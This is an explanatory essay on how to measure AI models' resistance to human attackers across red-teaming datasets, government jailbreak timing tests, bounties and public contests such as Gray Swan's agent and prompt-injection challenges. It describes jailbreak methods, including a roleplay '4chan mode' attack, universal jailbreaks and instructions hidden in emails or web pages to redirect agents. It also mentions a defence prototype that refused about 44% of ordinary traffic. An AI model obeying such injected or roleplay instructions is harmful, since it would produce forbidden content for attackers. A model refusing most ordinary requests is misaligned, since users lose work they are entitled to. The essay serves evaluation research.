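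Another option is a random slope, which lets the gap between models differ from person to person. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), a study of security professionals attacking a simulated network, had too few participants to fit one. Anthropic's busiest workers made hundreds of attacks each, so their data might well support it.

The personal effect removes from the comparison both constant differences in skill and constant differences in how generously people rate their own attacks. The second is useful because people disagreed a lot about what counts as success. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

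Adjusting for attackers, however, cannot fix a flaw in the automated scores. Rejection sampling uses those scores to pick replies and RLHF trains on them, so both types of model should score well almost by design. The workers' own ratings, which avoid this problem, also show rejection sampling as the hardest type to attack, but they show no clear trend with model size. The finding that larger RLHF models are harder to attack therefore depends only on the automated scores.

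### Models that did not exist at the start

The scoring model learned from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, so Anthropic had to collect many of those attacks before it could build any rejection-sampling or RLHF model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the same data collection, confirms that a version of the prompted model was at first the only one available. The prompted model received 17,739 of the attacks, and no other model received more than 3,081.

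So the twelve models cannot all have been available for random assignment over the same period. Random assignment makes the attackers comparable across models that were available at the same time, but it does not make the attackers from November 2021, when collection began, comparable to those from June 2022, when it ended.

Bai and colleagues did not keep the pool of workers fixed over that time, and they write that its quality probably improved. Early on, they reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and chose the best to continue. They also raised pay for conversations with rejection-sampling models after workers pointed out that these models replied more slowly. An attentive worker could therefore have recognised these models without being told.

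The personal effect can correct for turnover if enough people attacked both early and late models. It cannot correct for learning, because it gives each person one level of skill for the whole project. If Ines is better at her 600th attack than at her sixth, the regression uses something in between, and the models she attacks late look easier than they are. One could add a term for practice:

rating = model effect + personal effect + b × log(1 + earlier attacks) + noise

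The logarithm gives early practice more weight than late practice. A straight line would give implausible results over a project this long. At five conversations per task, 620 attacks are about 125 tasks, and over that many tasks the steady gain fitted in the chatbot-safety study would raise a worker's success rate from 5% to nearly 90%.

Estimating b requires people with different amounts of practice to attack the same model. This happens if newcomers keep joining or if an old model stays among the models assigned to attackers. If everyone starts together and each model is attacked in a different month, practice increases with each new model and the regression cannot separate the two effects. The documentation of Anthropic's released data lists no dates and no order of attacks, so outsiders cannot readily add the term.

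Learning by the attackers is therefore unlikely to explain why the rejection sampling model, a later addition, was the hardest to attack. The finding that the fourteen-conversation prompt made no difference is less certain, because a modest change in the crowdworkers could hide a small benefit.

A change in the instructions would need its own term. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, used one automated attacker and varied only its instructions, which they adapted from five real projects, including Anthropic's. Across 22,500 attacks on five models, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The attacker was a language model, so the effects on people may differ in size. But rewriting the instructions halfway through a project could shift the results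 even if the people and models stayed the same.

### Rating attackers and models together

Linear regression suits ratings from 0 to 4. When an attack simply succeeds or fails, the ability-minus-resistance formula can instead give the log-odds of success. *RedTeam Arena* (2024), from the research group LMSYS, uses a version of this formula for a game in which players try to make a model say a particular rude word. The log-odds that a player wins are the player's score minus the sum of a score for the model and a score for the prompt. Rating models and prompts separately requires much less data, because ten models and a hundred prompts need only 110 scores, while rating every combination would need 1,000.

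The scores change after every game. When a player wins, the player's score rises and the scores of the model and the prompt fall by the same amount. As players learn, their extra wins lower the score of a model that has not changed, so part of their learning looks like a loss of resistance. Holding the scores of one unchanged model and its prompts constant would give the scale a fixed point. The announcement describes the method but reports no findings about which models resist best.

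Nobody appears to have published a joint estimate of human attackers' ability and models' resistance in 2025 or 2026. Recent work instead fits such formulas to data from machine attackers or to stored text. Panfilov and colleagues used language models as attackers, and *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies Rasch's formula to attack prompts. The latter paper finds that combining the formula with information about how similarly models behave predicts their susceptibility better than using either alone.

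*IH-Challenge* collected suitable data on human attackers. Each of the 127 attackers was meant to attack ten combinations of a system and a type of task, which should supply plenty of links between attackers and systems, but the published results are raw success rates. Attackers also put unequal effort into the two models, averaging 52 attempts per task against the specially trained model and 33 against the original.

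Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, also report raw rates, from a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models whose names were disguised. They warn that a few skilled people probably influenced the results disproportionately. They offer as reassurance that most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and that this number had no clear relation to the success rate. But two models with the same number of attackers can still have attackers of very different skill. Since participants could switch between models, fitting attacker skill and model robustness jointly could test for this directly.

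Such a fit would have to handle extreme results. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a 2025 contest in which 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all eleven. The formula alone gives no finite ability estimate for someone who solves everything, because a higher ability always fits a perfect record better. Pulling estimates towards the average solves this, but a single bell curve may describe the crowd's abilities badly if it consists mostly of experts and beginners.

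Attackers' ability can also jump. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model that guards their account and try to get past other players' guards. Players can read every attack on their own account. Within a week, they had reused against other players 10.0% of the attacks that broke their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. Of the successful attacks that got the guard to grant access directly, 23.2% used texts that the player had received before first using them. A player can therefore improve suddenly after losing to an attack worth copying, and a smooth practice term would miss that.

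### What the crowd never tried

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that do not appear in the crowd's data, which includes 7,871 attacks on the three RLHF models. One was to ask the RLHF model to play a malevolent character. When staff told the model to enter "4chan mode", named after an internet forum known for abusive posts, it gave offensive replies.

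No adjustment within the crowd could have revealed this weakness, because a personal effect compares a worker with the other workers, and a model effect describes resistance to the attacks those workers thought of. If staff members had attacked several of the models under the same rules, the regression could have placed the staff on the same scale as the crowd. Ganguli and colleagues give no counts of the staff's attempts, so it is unclear whether roleplay worked better on RLHF models than on the other three types.

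## Hours needed to break a model: the UK AI Security Institute's timed tests

Ganguli and colleagues did not report how long Anthropic's staff took to find the attacks that the crowd had missed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, times its experts' attacks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the experts broke one leading system in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, to break another released six months later.

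Weaker attackers are unlikely to explain so large an increase. But the institute reports only one time for each system, and the two breaks were of different kinds, so the figure is a poor measure of how much resistance grew.

### One discovery, many failures

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer requests its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works across many such requests, so the attacker does not need a new trick for each one. Xander Davies, whose team at the institute does this testing, explains in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that this matters because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs something like a recipe that works every time.

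The institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, so reporting only whether they succeeded would make every system look the same. The time they needed varies, though Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

Redwood's times were averages over many breaks, whereas the institute measures how long its experts take to find a single jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests. Both tests in the December comparison concerned biological misuse. The first jailbreak succeeded on 98% of requests and the second on 89%. Reaching 98% on the second system would presumably have taken longer, so the comparison slightly understates the gap in time. An attempt counts as a success if the system complies, even if its answer is inaccurate or useless to a novice.

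### The case for better safeguards

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. If the chance of a break in any one minute fell by that factor, its log-odds fell by about 3.7, compared with 0.7 for Redwood's doubling. By the formula, the gain in resistance equals 3.7 plus any ability the experts gained between the two tests.

The institute's experts had many opportunities to become better attackers. OpenAI says that between May and August 2025 they repeatedly attacked its biosecurity safeguards, which it strengthened between rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers used what they learned about the system's design. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team responds with more sophisticated attacks. If the experts had become twice as fast between the two timed tests, the true increase in resistance would be 84-fold, not the measured 42-fold.

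The attackers would have to have become about 40 times slower for their decline to explain the whole result. By comparison, Redwood's contractors were only 1.5 to 1.7 times slower without the attack tool.

The improvement also has a plausible cause. Several companies had added layers of defence, including new safety training and monitors that check conversations as they happen, and were putting more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

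The institute's other timings suggest that such work matters. The times below come from its report and from Davies's talk:

| What differed | Quicker break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, on the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Developer, for biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

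The first row is the most informative because it compares the same model on both sides. Some monitors cover only biological requests, which would explain why the model is much easier to break on other requests. In the last row, "open-weight" means that anyone can download the model's parameters, so an attacker can switch off the monitors and cheaply train the model not to refuse.

A more capable model might also resist attacks better without any new defences, but the evidence for this is weak. Using attacks from a public competition, the AI Security Institute compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies points out that robustness rises slightly with capability, but far too little to explain a 40-fold change. If the second system really was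 more resistant, the more likely reason is its developer's work on defences.

### Two systems, perhaps two developers

The institute does not name the developers of the two systems in the headline comparison, and it says its report is not meant to compare specific models or developers. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". That wording suggests the two systems are successive models in the same line, which the report does not establish.

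In the second row of the table, two recent models from different developers took 30 minutes and five hours to break, a tenfold difference with hardly any time for progress between them. If the earlier system in the headline comparison came from a developer with weak defences and the later one from a developer with strong defences, a tenfold gap could have existed from the start, leaving only about a fourfold increase to explain.

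The report also does not say how many experts took part in each test or whether the same people took part in both. This is less worrying than the possible change of developer, because an ordinary change of staff should not make a specialist team 40 times slower.

### A known weakness and a new attack

In the first test, the experts found a publicly known weakness and used it, while in the second they had to develop a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time other people spent discovering the known weakness.

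Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to try the known attacks and seven hours to invent a new one, whichever system is the target. If a known attack still works on the first system, it falls in 10 minutes. The second developer has blocked that attack, so the second system lasts seven hours and ten minutes. Blocking one attack has multiplied the time to break by 43, although inventing a new attack is no harder than before. (These numbers are invented to match the real ones.)

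Whether this counts as greater resistance depends on the attacker. An attacker who can only copy published attacks would find the second system far harder to break, and the institute expects that a novice would need much longer than its experts to develop a new one. An expert who would have invented a new attack anyway would find the two systems equally hard if the public weakness were the only difference between them. The second system may well have been harder for that expert too. To find out, experts would have to ignore the public weakness and time a search for a new attack on the first system.

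An unchanged system also becomes easier to break as people publish attacks. Once somebody publishes the attack that took seven hours, the next expert may need only minutes. The institute ran its tests six months apart, and the systems were also released six months apart, so outsiders had had about as long to examine each one. The second system also had to withstand attacks published between the two tests. This makes it more likely that the improvement is real, at least against known attacks.

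### How little one time per system can show

Even with the same developer and the same kind of attack, luck could produce a large gap between two break times that each come from a single search. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, however long the search has already lasted, break times follow an exponential distribution. About one search in ten then ends within a tenth of the average time, and about one in ten takes more than 2.3 times the average.

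If two systems are equally resistant, the chance that the second takes more than r times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + r)

For r = 42 this is 1 in 43, or 2.3%. The same formula gives the margin of error. Since 1/(1 + 39) is 2.5%, the observed ratio will be within a factor of 39 of the true ratio 95% of the time. The 95% interval for the true ratio therefore runs from just above 1 (42/39) to about 1,600 (42 × 39). This interval barely excludes equal resistance, and it includes improvements far greater than 40-fold.

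More breaks would narrow the interval quickly:

| Independent breaks of each system | 95% interval around a 42-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 2 | 4 to 400 |
| 5 | 11 to 160 |
| 10 | 17 to 100 |

Breaking each system five times would take about 36 expert hours in all. Keeping the breaks independent would be harder, because an expert who has found one universal jailbreak cannot forget it before the next attempt. Five experts would have to work separately on each system.

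The exponential assumption is only illustrative. Applying a known attack is close to routine, so another expert would probably also have needed only minutes to break the first system. A new attack may be developed in stages, which makes the total time more predictable. If every break required four stages of equal average length, the interval would shrink to about 9 to 190. Differences in skill between experts would widen the interval. If times followed a bell curve on a log scale, with one expert in six needing more than 4.5 times the typical time and one in six needing less than 1/4.5 of it, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 2,700, which includes 1, meaning no improvement.

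None of these intervals accounts for how the institute chose its example. It had tested many systems and may have chosen this pair because the rise was so large. Under the exponential assumption, ten pairs of equally resistant systems would have a 21% chance of including at least one with a rise of 42-fold or more.

Still, the seven-hour result was probably not a fluke, because the institute also reports times of about five hours for well-defended models. However, the three five-hour entries in the table above may come from the same test.

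### Two OpenAI models in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

For GPT-5.6, the institute and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair. According to OpenAI, the experts found universal jailbreaks for the cybersecurity safeguards in every round, often within hours. OpenAI had added classifiers since GPT-5.5 that check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful output, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak does not appear to have risen much, if at all.

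GPT-5.6's safeguards could be considerably harder to break than GPT-5.5's, even though the experts needed a similar number of hours. While attacking GPT-5.6, the experts could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this. OpenAI does not describe the experts' access to GPT-5.5, so we don't know how much of this advantage was new. The experts may also have brought practice and ideas from the earlier test.

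OpenAI measured its next model, GPT-6 Astra, by refusal rate. In September, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Running the same tests on both models avoids the problem of attackers improving in between. But a refusal rate does not measure how long an expert would need to find a new universal jailbreak for Astra.

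### When machines do part of the work

The number of expert hours needed to break a model is a weaker measure of its robustness once software can search for attacks unattended. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The private firms that test OpenAI's safeguards already combine human and automated methods, and OpenAI says many of their testers build up knowledge from one launch to the next. In its accounts of the institute's tests on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI does not separate human work from automated work.

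A system twice as hard to break as one that took an expert seven hours should take fourteen. If automation has since made the expert four times as fast, it will take only three and a half, and so look half as hard as the earlier system. Recording computing time and the number of queries alongside the expert's hours would at least show that the method of attack had changed.

Human and machine hours can't be added together, though. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found at first let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, but none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The institute's experts, who had inside access, still found working jailbreaks within hours.

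Human effort and computing can both be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Under identical test conditions, the costs differed by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000.

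If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, $14,000 buys 70 hours. The institute's experts often needed far less than that to get past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. The two results may still be consistent, because the institute's team had inside access and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the team reported before launch. The dollar cost also depends on the attackers' skill and access, and it will fall if computing gets cheaper, even if the model doesn't change. For the two unbroken models, $14,000 is only a lower bound, so we can't tell from the leaderboard which is harder to break.

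## Bounties and open competitions, where the attackers choose to come

The UK AI Security Institute assigns its own experts to attack a model. In a bounty or public contest, attackers decide for themselves whether to take part, which model to attack and when to give up. Prizes, publicity and expected difficulty all influence these decisions. A new defence can therefore change the attacker pool through its reputation, before anyone has tried to break it.

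### Who enters and who gives up

Suppose an attacker whose time is worth $100 an hour is deciding whether to try for a $15,000 bounty. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of winning, the bounty is worth $1,500 to her, or 15 hours of work. If news of a stronger defence lowers her estimate to 2%, the bounty is worth only three hours. She is then less likely to find a break, even if the new defence is no better than the old one. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of resistance if most attackers believed from the start that nobody could win it.

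A success rate can move in either direction. In this invented example the model never changes, experts succeed on 6% of their attempts, and novices succeed on 1%:

| | Expert attempts | Novice attempts | Breaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest | 200 | 800 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Discouraged novices stay away | 200 | 400 | 16 | 2.7% |
| Experts leave for a better-paid contest | 100 | 800 | 14 | 1.6% |

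The success rate rises by a third when the novices stay away, even though the attackers find fewer breaks, and falls by more than a fifth when the experts leave.

### Anthropic's bounty and its public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks. Classifiers check users' prompts and the model's answers, and block anything that a written set of rules forbids. Anthropic tested the defence first with invited attackers and then with the public.

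About 800 people applied for the invited bounty. Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to grade most of the applications for effort, skill and ethics, then invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, which meant making at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. If the most skilled of the other 222 decided the task was not worth their time, the active participants were a weaker group than the one Anthropic had selected.

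The public demonstration followed in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports how it went. The two stages differed in almost every respect:

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Who could attack | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Attackers counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
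| Hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader that attackers could rerun |
| Standard for an answer | Half the score of an unguarded model's answer | Enough details in common with an unguarded model's answer |
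| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered | None at first; from the third day, $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four winners, one with a universal jailbreak |

The defence probably differed too. The bounty tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for normal use. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The announcement does not specify which version the public attacked, but the public test's focus on chemical weapons matches the updated version.

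Even the two counts of attackers cover different groups. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question and gives the same number for all participants. The total therefore seems to leave out everyone who tried the first question and failed, whereas the bounty's count of active participants can include people who answered nothing.

The difference in the last row, between one universal jailbreak and none, is very little evidence that the newer defence was weaker or that the public was more skilled than the invited group. The demonstration supplied 44% of the combined hours, so if such jailbreaks turned up at the same rate per hour in both stages, a single discovery would have a 44% chance of falling in the demonstration.

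The demonstration provides better evidence about changes among the attackers, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and then four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Any increase in success must have come from the attackers. Practice, time to work through the questions and newcomers drawn by the prize money could all have contributed. If Anthropic had switched to a slightly better classifier on the fifth day, the results would have made it look worse than the old one.

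Replaying attacks from the bounty made the system look more robust. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the attackers' queries on several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against one with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% once both classifiers were in place. Improved classifiers did better still, but the researchers caution that nobody had aimed these attacks at them. If the demonstration used similar classifiers, attackers who could target them found a universal jailbreak in less than a week.

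The scoring also limits what can be learned from the bounty. Many of the best submissions earned points by exploiting the grading rules and contained less useful information than their scores suggested. Attackers received their money once an answer reached half the score of an unguarded one, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

Anthropic has run further bounties since. In May 2025, it announced in an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that one programme had ended and that its participants would move to a new invite-only programme on Claude Opus 4. They brought their experience with them, while new applicants could still join. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which covers the next generation of the defence, credits attackers organised through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, as well as the UK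 AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI. Comparing the generations by how well attackers did would mix the effect of the new classifiers with the effects of several changes in who was attacking.

### Twenty-two models in one contest

A contest can compare models more fairly if it tests them all at once. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. In 44 scenarios, 22 models acted as agents with simulated tools, and attackers tried to make them break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded.

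Gray Swan (2025) published an attack success rate for each model, calculated as breaks divided by chats. The rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The organisers hid the models' names, so a developer's reputation could not easily deter or attract attackers.

Most of the models faced the same crowd during the same month, but attackers could choose their targets, so the mix of people attacking each model may have differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode off received 118,905 chats, while Llama 3.1 405B received only 57,382. The scoring rules probably contributed to this gap. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, each person could score only once for a given behaviour on a given model. Attackers who quickly broke a weak model had no reason to keep trying to elicit the same behaviour from it, so they spent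 more of their time on resistant models.

The prizes, $171,800 in total, encouraged different kinds of people:

| Prize | Amount | Whom it encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for the most breaks | $86,000 | Skilled people with a lot of time |
| Pools divided among breaks | $45,000 | Anyone who could find some breaks |
| First to break a model on all of a wave's behaviours | $25,800 | Fast specialists |
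| Finding harmless requests that models refused | $10,000 | People testing for excessive caution |
| First 50 newcomers to score a break | $5,000 | Beginners |

The contest also offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most breaks. Those ten made up about 0.5% of the participants but scored 8,955 breaks, about a seventh of the total. If a few of them had skipped the contest, every model might have looked somewhat more resistant.

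Five of the ten tied at 924 breaks, which suggests they had broken everything the scoring allowed. If so, they attacked nearly every model on nearly every task. Gray Swan could compare how many attempts each of them needed per break on each model, which would hold the attackers constant, much as Redwood's rotation did.

The organisers added OpenAI's o3 and an unnamed model near the end, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the attack success rate against o3, because the attackers had already practised for weeks. That rate was 2.50%, the sixth lowest. If the attackers had improved by 0.5 in log-odds by then, the rate against the earlier crowd would have been about 1.5%, close to the most resistant model's. An improvement of 0.5 is less than the lone annotator gained in two sessions. The scenarios also changed each week, so o3 may have faced an easier or harder mix of tasks.

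### Successive contests without a common model

Gray Swan's next large contest concerned indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian and colleagues report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts across 41 scenarios. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The lowest attack success rate fell from 1.47% in the first contest to 0.5% in the second, or by 1.1 in log-odds. Claude models had the lowest rate both times, but the drop does not by itself show progress by Anthropic, because the contests differed. The second used new scenarios, and attackers usually had to conceal the attack from the user as well as carry it out, which makes success rarer. The pool also shrank from almost 2,000 people to 464, and the prize money from $171,800 to $40,000. None of the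 models that Gray Swan named in the first results took part in the second contest, so there is no unchanged model from which to estimate how much harder the rules were or how much the crowd had changed.

The prize money came to about $86 per participant in both contests. Two contests are far too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this if people keep entering until the average reward no longer seems worth the effort. If so, doubling the prizes would roughly double the number of entrants, and the additional entrants might be less skilled than those who would have entered anyway.

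During the second contest, the number of breaks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the success rate stayed about constant. The same thing happened with the unchanged model in the 20-round experiment, and the same explanations are possible here.

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios and the latest models each time. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Frequent rounds give developers up-to-date attacks, but changing the scenarios and the models together makes progress between rounds hard to measure.

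### Replaying the collected attacks

Testing models on the same stored attacks can prevent changes in the crowd from distorting the comparison. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the first contest, up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A single attack per behaviour succeeded for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. When ten attacks were tried per behaviour, at least one succeeded for nearly all behaviours on most models.

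If attacks aimed at other models often succeed against a model, that is strong evidence of weakness, because people who could adapt their attacks to it should do at least as well. A low success rate is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the attacks weren't adapted to the model and its developer may have trained on them. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the leaderboard private to prevent such overfitting, but Gray Swan gave the sponsoring developers the full set of attacks so that they could test later models. A developer that also trained on that set could lower the success rate of replayed attacks without making its model harder for a newcomer to break.

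The choice of stored attacks also matters. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but had not transferred to any closed-source model, so resisting all 95 is weak evidence of robustness. *CT0* (2026), a report on a language model for cybersecurity, replays 89 of them and, as a check, also runs the scenarios with neutral text in place of the attack. In one scenario, the automatic scoring still recorded a successful attack on both models tested, so the injected text may not have caused the "break" recorded there.

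### When established defences met a new crowd

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations typically used stored attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. The researchers adapted their automated attacks to each defence and also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

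The contest covered some of the defences, including Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stored attacks. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions. Contestants collectively broke all 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that allowed a comparison with an automated search, while the search broke 69%.

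The individual success rates are more revealing about the attackers. For five defences, contestants attacked the same task with and without the defence, on six models each. They did not know that a defence might be present. The published rates give this count:

| Defence | Models with a higher success rate when defended | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Protect AI Detector | 4 | 0 | 2 |
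| Spotlighting | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MELON | 1 | 5 | 0 |

In 17 of 30 comparisons, attackers did better against the defended version. With PromptGuard, their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard is a filter that looks for injected instructions, so it should stop some attacks and make none easier. The rate more likely rose because the attacks on the two versions differed in quality or came from different people. If the filter did no harm, these differences raised the log-odds of success by at least 1.1. Contestants may have practised on the undefended version first, or the more skilled ones may have spent more time on the defended one.

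The scoring could also have affected the success rates. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shortened versions. A challenge with many such people could have a very different success rate from one where most were still looking for their first successful attack.

The broader result is that a defence can stop the attacks its designers know about and still fail against new, motivated people. This matters to developers who test each new model on a familiar pool of attackers. As with Redwood's contractors, the pool's success rate may fall partly because retraining blocked its favourite approaches. The contest supports this concern only by analogy, because the published defences had mostly faced stored or automated attacks, not a regular human team.

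A large crowd can break both a weak defence and a considerably stronger one, because small chances of success add up over many people just as they do over many tries. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show that the defences achieved nothing. MELON lowered the attack success rate on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, and contestants still got past it.

### Skills that a fixed team lacks

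Supporters of open contests reasonably reply to concerns about self-selection that real attackers choose themselves too. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre helped analyse the prompt-injection contest, argues that such contests give a better idea of how defences will fare against real adversaries. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* adds that outsiders find flaws that a company's own team might miss.

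Nasr and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Only three people tried all 29 combinations, and the best of them broke 75%. A company that hired only that person would have missed about a quarter of the weaknesses the crowd found, although the person might have found some of these with more time. Anthropic's demonstration also supports this, since only four of its 339 participants passed every question, and a small team could easily have included none of them.

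A contest reaches only the people who hear about it, accept its rules and find the prizes worth their time. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a co-founder of Gray Swan overstates the reach of the company's contests by describing them as a test against "essentially the whole world of red-teamers". Criminals with a working attack may earn more by keeping it secret, and the first contest banned automated tools that a real attacker would be free to use.

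Open contests are good at finding weaknesses because entrants bring new skills, but those skills also make success rates hard to compare over time. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a redesigned platform intended to make the work accessible to people "of all backgrounds". Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts the prize money at $300,000, more than seven times that of the earlier prompt-injection contest. The larger prizes should attract more experts and raise the success rate, while the simpler platform should attract more beginners and lower it.

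## Hosts and parasites tested across time

Gray Swan's first two contests had no model in common, and nobody could bring back the first crowd as it was in April 2025. Biologists who study parasites have a similar problem. Hosts and parasites both evolve, so the infection rate in any one year depends on both. But for some species, researchers can store hosts and parasites and revive them years later. They can then run a time-shift experiment, in which they expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates. Such an experiment can also fill the two cells off the diagonal of the four-cell table, which successive rounds of attack leave empty.

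### Water fleas from dated mud

The water flea *Daphnia magna* produces dormant eggs, and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa* leaves dormant spores. Both sink into pond mud and survive there for decades. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) took two cores of mud from a shallow Belgian pond and cut them into two-centimetre layers. Each layer covered about two to four years, and the oldest was up to 39 years old.

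The researchers hatched water fleas from each layer of mud and collected parasites by exposing other water fleas to the mud. Every parasite went through a growth cycle in live hosts before the test, so spores from deep layers were physiologically no older than the rest. The researchers then exposed each group of water fleas to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above, and counted infections after about three and a half weeks. With eight layers, this design covers 22 of the 64 possible pairings of host layer and parasite layer.

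| Parasites' date, relative to the hosts | Share of hosts infected | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 55% | 0.20 |
| Same | 65% | 0.62 |
| Future | 57% | 0.28 |

Parasites from the hosts' own time did best, outperforming past parasites in 10 of 13 comparisons and future parasites in 11 of 13. The evidence is moderate, since the overall effect of date only just reached significance (P = 0.05). The effect was clear in the core with three parasite samples per layer but not in the core with only one. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that parasite samples from the same layer differ a lot, so one sample represents its layer poorly, just as one attacker would poorly represent a varied group of attackers.

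The infection rate for hosts and parasites from the same layer showed no net trend across the layers. A researcher with only those pairings would have seen a flat line, as a developer does when the fooling rate stays the same from round to round. The pairings from different layers show that both sides were changing. Hosts from one layer fared differently against parasites of different dates, so the parasites had changed. The hosts had changed too, since parasites from one layer did better or worse depending on the date of the hosts they met.

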